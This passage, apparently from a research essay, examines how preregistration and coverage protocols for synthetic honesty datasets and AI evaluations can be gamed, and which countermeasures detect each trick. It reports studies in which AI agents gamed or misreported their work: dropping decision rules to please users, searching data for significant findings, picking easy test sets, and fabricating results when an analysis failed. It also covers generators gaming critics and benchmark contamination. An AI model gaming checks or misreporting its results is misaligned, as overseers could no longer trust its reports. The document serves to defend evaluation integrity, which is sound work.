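| Likely delay | Less than a day | One to two weeks | Several weeks or months |
| What outsiders can verify | Nothing | That the released plan is the original one | Whether the dataset matches the plan |
| Best use | Experiments and urgent fixes | Final training data and published evaluations | Evaluations that support major safety claims |

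The internal record takes two hours and is worth making for almost any generated dataset. Without it, a team may be unable to work out months later which cells it meant to fill or which critic it used. The record doesn't protect outsiders against a developer who rewrites it, but most experimental datasets never support a public claim, so they don't need that protection.

A sealed registration makes sense when the developer will train a released model on the data or publish a score. Most of the work is reading the data, which a careful developer should do anyway. Hashing and timestamping the file take minutes, so a developer who has already written the protocol and checked the data has little reason to skip them.

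An external audit is worth paying for when other people rely on the result and can't check it themselves. The clearest case is an evaluation that a company cites as evidence that a model is safe to release, particularly if it tests for risks from weapons or from agents that act without supervision. A benchmark that many laboratories use is also a good candidate, because they can share one audit. If 30 laboratories split the 300 hours equally, each would pay for 10 hours.

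For training data, whether to add the audit depends on how much a missed gap would cost. The audit takes 160 hours on top of a sealed registration, or $8,000 at $50 an hour. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a serious gap in time, it pays for itself when fixing that gap after release would cost more than $160,000. A cost that high is plausible for a model with millions of users, but not for a small research model that a team can retrain in an afternoon.

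## How a protocol can be gamed

A developer who wants credit for a protocol without its burdens can often comply in form only. Most ways of doing this leave evidence, but someone has to look for it. The table shows how they would look in the honesty dataset.

| Method | Trace | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Register after seeing the results | Generation logs older than the registration; an almost empty exploration log | Prompts that use a public random number released after registration |
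| Write vague criteria | Outsiders who apply the rules get different results | Numbers and borderline examples that someone outside the team has tried |
| Register several plans and reveal one | Sealed deposits that nobody opens | A public count of deposits, with an opening date for each |
| Amend without giving a reason | Differences between versions | Coverage figures for both the original and the amended plan |
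| Fill cells with near-duplicates | One situation that recurs under different names and subjects | A count of distinct situations |
| Leave awkward areas off the map | Real incidents that fit no cell | Extra cells that outsiders choose |
| Let the generator write for the critic | High scores from the critic and low ones from human readers | A second critic that plays no part in training the generator |

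### Late registrations and spare ones

The simplest trick is to generate the 12,000 conversations first, then write and register a protocol that they already satisfy. Vaccaro partly concedes this objection, since dishonest researchers can always lie. But under her template they would have to lie in writing about their pilot runs and about not having started, which is riskier. This will probably deter careless people more than determined ones. A developer that runs its own generator also controls the logs that could expose it.

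Outsiders can still be suspicious of a record that looks too clean, since even Li and Sreedhar's careful plan included wrong predictions. For example, a developer whose first pilot filled all 800 cells should explain how it did so.

Sealed registration also makes it easy for a developer to deposit hashes of, say, ten protocols, each with a different map, and later open only the one that gives the highest coverage. The opened file would still be older than the dataset.

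*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish a single score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure how much this choice could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

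Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could be chance, and a company that published only the higher score would be reporting a lucky result. If a company tested 27 identical copies, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true one. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they show that Meta could have picked its highest-scoring version but not how much it gained. Many of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They mainly recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

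Lu follows a similar rule within one research programme. A permanent catalogue lists all 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative, although the paper describes only five in full. But nobody outside the programme supervises the catalogue, so readers have to trust that it is complete.

### Missing rules and late changes

A vague criterion lets a developer decide afterwards what counts as success. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, for example, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent. They then repeated the runs, telling the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of runs in which Claude Code supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18, although its estimates hardly changed and the share of estimates that were significant in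 the expected direction rose only from 19% to 26%.

Claude Code did this mostly by leaving out the decision rule. In 10 of the ordinary runs, it quoted a rule from its own plan in its conclusion, such as requiring four of six results to be significant. With the new instruction, it did so in only 2. Codex, OpenAI's agent, changed little (from 3 runs to 5), even though none of its ordinary plans contained an explicit rule. A missing rule therefore doesn't create bias by itself, but it lets an agent that is trying to please its user reach any verdict.

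A stranger could apply the rule "at least 15 accepted conversations in 95% of cells", whereas "broad coverage of agent settings" can be interpreted to fit whatever data was produced.

Two of Claude Code's runs did something closer to an unexplained amendment. One introduced a new rule in its conclusion, based on how many effects were in the right direction. The other used a loose count instead of the test that its main analysis required. A developer could do the same by cutting the quota from 15 to nine in 60 difficult cells on the last day. If the other 740 cells are full, coverage rises from 92.5% to 100%. Publishing both figures removes most of the benefit. A developer could still hide the change among a hundred harmless corrections, so the register should list changes to quotas, criteria and the map separately.

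### One story in fifty versions

A developer could write 15 situations for each of the 16 combinations of setting and pressure, or 240 in all, and adapt each one to ten subjects and five languages. This would produce exactly 12,000 conversations and fill every cell, with no duplicates within a cell. For example, the tax calculator with two failed tests would become a dosage calculator with two failed tests, first in English and then in Hindi. An embedding measure would probably rate the dataset as varied too, because the subjects differ.

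Parallel versions of a conversation in different languages are useful for comparing languages, and including them is fine if the developer discloses it. Advertising them as 12,000 different situations is misleading. An auditor could have a model summarise each conversation in one English sentence that omits the subject, then count the distinct summaries. Someone would still have to decide when two summaries describe the same situation.

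Coding agents produce this kind of repetition even without an incentive. Claude Code produced 1,058 analyses in its 20 ordinary runs, and 35% of those analyses exactly matched another. The share for human teams was similar, at 32%, but their largest group of identical analyses contained three, while Claude Code's contained 18.

### Deleting a setting from the map

Suppose the developer has filled every cell for ordinary chats, coding agents and computer-use agents but has no conversations among several agents. That setting accounts for 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 cells, so coverage is 600 ÷ 800 = 75%. The developer then deletes the setting from the protocol, which raises coverage to 600 ÷ 600 = 100% without changing any conversations.

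Merging settings is harder to notice. If the developer combines coding agents and groups of agents into one setting called "agentic work", the map again has 600 cells, and the coding conversations fill every cell in the merged setting. The developer can also raise the coverage figure by splitting a setting. Dividing ordinary chat into five kinds gives a map of 1,600 cells, and the developer can fill 1,400 of them (87.5%) by writing more of the easiest conversations.

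A company can have a legitimate reason to delete a setting. If its product never works with other agents, it doesn't need those cells, but it should then describe the dataset as covering honesty in a single assistant, and publish both coverage percentages and its reason for the deletion. Registration won't help if the developer drops the setting during exploration, before there is an official map. An outside list of incidents is a better check, because deleting a setting raises coverage of the map but leaves more incidents without a cell. If 12 of the 60 held-out reports already fit no cell, and another 10 belong to the deleted setting, the number without a cell rises to 22.

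AI systems may choose convenient test sets without being told to. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked two systems that automate whole research projects to choose four of 20 test sets for an invented puzzle. The test sets had meaningless names and covered five levels of difficulty. When one system, the AI Scientist v2, saw no earlier results, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest level, about what would be expected by chance. When it saw the best previous score on each set, the share rose to 47.1%.

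The system may have treated a high score as a sign of a good test set rather than an easy one. The other system, Agent Laboratory, mostly picked the first four on the list. Both systems used models that are now old. Even so, a developer who has a model draw or prune the map shouldn't show the model which cells are already full.

### Agents that search for a result

Recent agents also search for favourable results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) invented a trial of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date and which participants to include. An analysis fixed in advance should produce a significant result by chance about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and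 GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

The data had nine outcomes at two dates, so testing each one once would produce at least one false positive 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Luna's 98% requires more searching, such as trying different subgroups. Luna reached that rate even though its prompt asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The agents sometimes adjusted their results for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

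Gunsilius and colleagues can detect the search because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They give fresh copies of the agent random tenths of the data. They record how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as favourable as before (a) and when it looks less favourable (b). If p is the reported p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong when there is no effect, then:

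Corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In Luna's simulations, a was 10.1% and b was 0.31%. At those rates, a reported p of 0.03 becomes about 0.50. The correction reduced false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it requires hundreds of reruns and misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the test fixed in advance detected the increase 79% of the time and the corrected test detected it 50% of the time.

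Nobody appears to have tried this on coverage reports. An agent that writes a coverage report could choose among maps, critics and minimum scores in much the same way. The developer could rerun the agent on random parts of the dataset and check whether it prefers a map only when that map produces a high coverage figure.

Users also push agents to search for favorable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps companies compare versions of a product. Users occasionally got it to look for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a reason to drop an inconvenient date.

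### Generators and critics that chase the score

If the developer rewards a generator for each accepted item, the generator could game the protocol even if nobody intends it to. For example, in a Swahili conversation, a user might tell a coding agent to fix a bug or be replaced, then ask whether the tests pass. They do, and the agent says so. The conversation contains a fact, a threat and a true statement of the fact, so a critic could easily accept it under the protocol's four conditions, even though the agent had no reason to lie. Such conversations are much easier to write than real dilemmas, and a generator could fill all 200 threat cells with them.

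That scenario is conjecture, since no study appears to have trained a generator on a coverage score, but there is evidence of related behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on a judge's feedback may learn the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes mislabeling among the failures of frontier models acting as agents.

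Luo and colleagues tested the component that decides which experiments to report in two research systems. They reversed the order of five experiments' test scores and left the training and validation results unchanged. Both systems favoured experiments with good test scores even when the other results were weak. Both also sometimes used only part of the dataset, or invented a new one, without saying so in the finished paper. In at least some cases the reason recorded in the logs was speed, so this looks more like taking a shortcut than deceit, but it still misleads readers.

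Pressure can also make an agent hide a failure. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex had correctly concluded that they could not complete an analysis. When a prompt nudged them towards the published findings, both instead made up plausible results using numbers from the original paper. A generator that writes poor Swahili might likewise produce filler instead of reporting a shortfall.

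Counting only conversations in which honest and dishonest answers differ would close the loophole in the threat example. Other loopholes will remain, so the critic that rewards the generator should not also decide which conversations count towards the quota.

### Publishing the test categories

Outsiders can criticise a coverage map only if they can see it, but publishing it also lets developers train on the test categories it lists. That is the purpose of a map for training data. In an evaluation, it can produce a high score that is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere, as when Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios failed to improve results on held-out audits.

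Developers can raise a score without the actual test questions. *soft contamination* reports that the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, contained items that matched the meaning of 76% of the questions in one programming benchmark and all of those in another. Training on such items raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. In the more realistic experiments, scores also rose by 13 to 19 points on questions from the same benchmark that had no match among the training items. The gains usually did not extend to related benchmarks.

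Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test built from the same kind of data rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

These results weaken a common check, which compares a model's scores on published and hidden questions chosen in the same way. A model that does much better on the published set has probably trained on it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, made this comparison for 13 models, and no model's two scores differed by more than 0.16 points. The check can catch memorised answers, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that could reproduce complete benchmark questions with their reference answers. But if training on similar questions also raises scores on the hidden set, both scores can be inflated while the gap stays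 small.

Evaluators therefore need to hide some whole categories, as well as individual questions. Suppose a model is honest in 70% of conversations from published categories and 68% from hidden ones. After further training, the figures are 95% and 78%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 17, so 15 of the 25 points gained on the published categories are probably specific to them. Burstein, Adiga and colleagues define an Inflation Score on this principle in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*. They developed it for generated training data that resemble a benchmark without containing its questions. Standard decontamination tools miss such data.

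In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) instead give every model the same training on a benchmark before testing it. This is a sensible way to compare what models can learn, but it wouldn't suit the honesty evaluation because the extra training would change the behaviour evaluators want to observe.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the main settings, the criteria and the number of hidden categories before the test, and to keep the conversations and the hidden categories private until afterward. Critics could then notice if a main setting was missing, but they couldn't judge the finer divisions until the rest was published.

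### What the defences leave open

A developer could deposit ten sealed plans, then reveal only the best one without disclosing the others. A registry can prevent this if it counts every deposit, links deposits to a project, and makes them all public by a fixed date. It can't count plans that the developer never deposited, or ones deposited elsewhere under a subsidiary's name.

Sealed categories work only once, because developers can train the next model on them after evaluators reveal them. Each round therefore needs new categories. Keeping categories sealed for longer may not help much. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) found that once the general character of the questions became known, private test sets did not prevent saturation, in which scores bunch too closely to separate the best models. Scores can also saturate because models have really improved, so this is only modest evidence that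 developers train towards the test.

Reserve cells are the most direct answer to a deleted setting because outsiders choose them, but those outsiders have to be independent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and that Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after OpenAI had announced a score on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but readers needed to know about the funding to judge the score. A protocol should therefore state who pays the people who choose the reserve cells. Outsiders may also overlook the same situations as the developer.

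Random inspection works well against widespread padding. If a developer has padded 80 of the 800 cells, an inspector who reads 20 cells at random has about an 88% chance of reading a padded one. If only five are padded, the chance is 12%. Inspectors also need to see how the developer made the data. When Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for flaws in AI-written research, its verdicts were right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code.

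Independent critics help when a generator has learned one critic's habits, but critics from different companies still share many errors. Independence is also easy to misjudge. Lu's programme treated GPT-2 as an independent model family partly because of how it represents word positions, but another family that the study treated as independent used the same method.

### Could a protocol give weak data false authority?

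A dataset of 12,000 dull conversations could pass every formal check and look more trustworthy than it is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this problem as "safetywashing", in which organisations meet formal measures that do little for safety. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets written after an evaluation can give "a false sense of quality". McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests.

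The objection is a good reason not to award badges or publish a single percentage, but a less convincing reason to have no protocol, because companies already make confident claims without one. Carro and colleagues say that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. A registered map lets readers point to the 200 empty cells, which is easier than criticising a choice that nobody wrote down.

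The developer still has to claim only what the evidence supports. After an inspection, it could report that "600 of 800 planned cells are full, there are no conversations among several agents, and outsiders have read 20 cells". That is less impressive than "100% coverage", but a buyer who needs a model to work with other agents would know not to rely on the dataset.
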